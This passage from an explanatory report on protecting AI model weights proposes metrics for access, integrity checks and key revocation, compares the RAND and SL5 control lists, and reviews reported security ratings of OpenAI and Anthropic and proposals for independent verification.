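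| Age of unused permissions | Days since anyone used each read or decrypt permission | No more than 90 days, except for emergency and backup access | An average can hide one very old permission |
| Time to revoke | Time from the decision to the last successful key request, and to the last answer from a running model | Minutes, confirmed by a timed test | Starting the clock at the command leaves out the search for an authorized person |

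Suppose the deployment record lists 40 server starts in a month, but the verifier's log lists only 39 successful checks. The remaining start needs an explanation, because one unchecked server is enough to run an altered model. For numbers this small, the owner should report the exceptions instead of a percentage, since "97.5 percent verified" can make the gap seem unimportant.

Even if revocation takes effect within five minutes, a thief with a fast connection may already have copied the model. Revocation still limits what else the thief can take, but it doesn't justify relaxing the rules about who can read the files.

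The number of identities able to read plaintext can rise for legitimate reasons. An increase from four to nine in three months, for example, may mean the owner has added a second release team. The person judging the work should ask to see the approval for each new identity, because a planned change and a mistake can produce the same total.

### What the published control lists cover

Published lists of security controls can help an assessor find subjects that these tests leave out. The lists have different purposes, and each covers subjects besides access roles, file integrity and keys.

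*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues at RAND, 2026) covers AI systems of all types. It comes with a tool that suggests controls based on the user's answers. One of the guide's several lists contains 19 controls for model weights. By a simple count, eight concern access permissions, encryption or integrity. The other 11 cover matters such as backups, inventories, networks, buildings and software updates.

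RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes a much longer list of 262 controls against organized cybercrime and insiders, the attackers that the third of RAND's five security levels should withstand. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them to be introduced in stages over six to 12 months. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. The report's summary doesn't give the number of controls that concern roles, integrity or keys.

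An organization starting from nothing would have to introduce roughly one control every working day to finish in a year (about 250 working days), or two a day to finish in six months. The timetable is more realistic for a company that already follows a large part of the NIST catalog.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also builds on the NIST catalog. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a nonprofit that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft with 43 controls in ten families. At most five directly concern roles, code signatures or keys: two-person approval, sensitivity levels for jobs, signed code, protected key storage and approved encryption modules.

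The table quotes one control on each subject from the two lists.

| Subject | RAND's guide | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | "Restrict access to model weights using role-based and privilege-based controls." | "At least one SenL-5 custodian must participate in dual authorization for weight operations." |
| Integrity | "Verify the integrity of model weights using hashing, checksums, and digital signatures." | "AI accelerators verify that code is cryptographically signed before execution." |
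| Encryption and keys | "Encrypt model weights at rest and in transit to ensure confidentiality and integrity." | "The host system cannot access this key storage." |
| Share of the list | 8 of 19 weight controls | At most 5 of 43 controls |

"SenL-5" is the highest of five sensitivity levels for staff and covers people with custody of the weights. "This key storage" is a secure part of the AI chip, separate from the host computer.

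The controls in RAND's guide closely match the work described in earlier sections, but they are too general to serve as tests. A program that computes digests but never compares them could appear to satisfy the integrity control. In the encryption control, RAND also overstates what encryption alone provides, since only an authenticated method such as AES-GCM reveals changes. None of the 19 controls covers who should hold the keys, and the one on backups doesn't include trying to restore a backup.

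None of the SL5 draft's 43 controls requires a digest or signature for stored weights, so an organization could meet them all and still lack a manifest for its model. The draft's signature control applies to the code that runs on the AI chips. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips, and leaves more ordinary controls to existing government standards.

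The draft is more specific about testing than RAND's guide. Before accepting AI chips, an organization must test a sample to confirm that the host computer can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. The draft also requires organizations to test whether data can leave the network, but lets each one decide how often.

An owner who passes every test in the plan has good evidence about access to stored files, signatures and keys. That isn't enough to claim SL3, let alone SL5, because most of the remaining controls concern other matters, such as vetting staff, securing buildings and checking suppliers.

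### What developers disclose and outsiders can check

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published a RAND security level for their own systems, so the available ratings come from others. The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that security assessments placed both companies at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report.

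Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates frontier AI companies' security slightly higher, as broadly equivalent to SL3.

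These ratings fit Thiergart's May 2025 estimate that most frontier laboratories were moving from SL2 into SL3. The agreement is some reassurance that the estimates are roughly right, but it is weak evidence of progress, because the estimators may rely on the same contacts and none has published test results.

Anthropic describes some of its controls in the weight security section of its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. The company added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about its own security is credible because it doesn't flatter the company, but outsiders can't confirm the claim about its competitors.

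In response to the December report, Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither response, as ProtoThema reports it, includes a rating or a test result.

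Outsiders can check much more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download the files, verify the signature and compare the digests. When the weights are private, outsiders can't see the permissions, count the copies or watch a server refuse an altered file unless the developer gives them access.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four governance approaches, drawing on interviews and on seven security regimes in other US industries. Government-enforced standards would provide the strongest verification, through inspections, audits, government penetration tests and whistleblower protection, but would cost the industry the most. Security requirements for companies that sell to the federal government, or an industry-run certification program, would rely on outside assessors but cover only companies that choose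 to take part. Self-regulation would cost companies the least, and Mitch and colleagues expect it to provide the least security.

The SL5 draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its buildings, but lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An employee may know the systems better than any outside assessor, but has a reason to avoid a finding that would delay the next model.

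Support for outside checks is growing. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that laboratories should "frankly be required to do a lot more". ProtoThema reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to assess models and safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) now gives auditors procedures for judging whether a company has implemented its controls. But there is still no agreed government guideline for weights. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that defense and intelligence agencies help develop one and test it in a government facility.

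Developers can reasonably keep some details secret, since a full description of their defenses would help attackers. They could still let an independent assessor choose the file, role and time for each test, watch the result and publish a short statement. For example, the assessor could report that the server rejected an altered model and that revoking a key took six minutes, without revealing where the model is stored or how the network is arranged.
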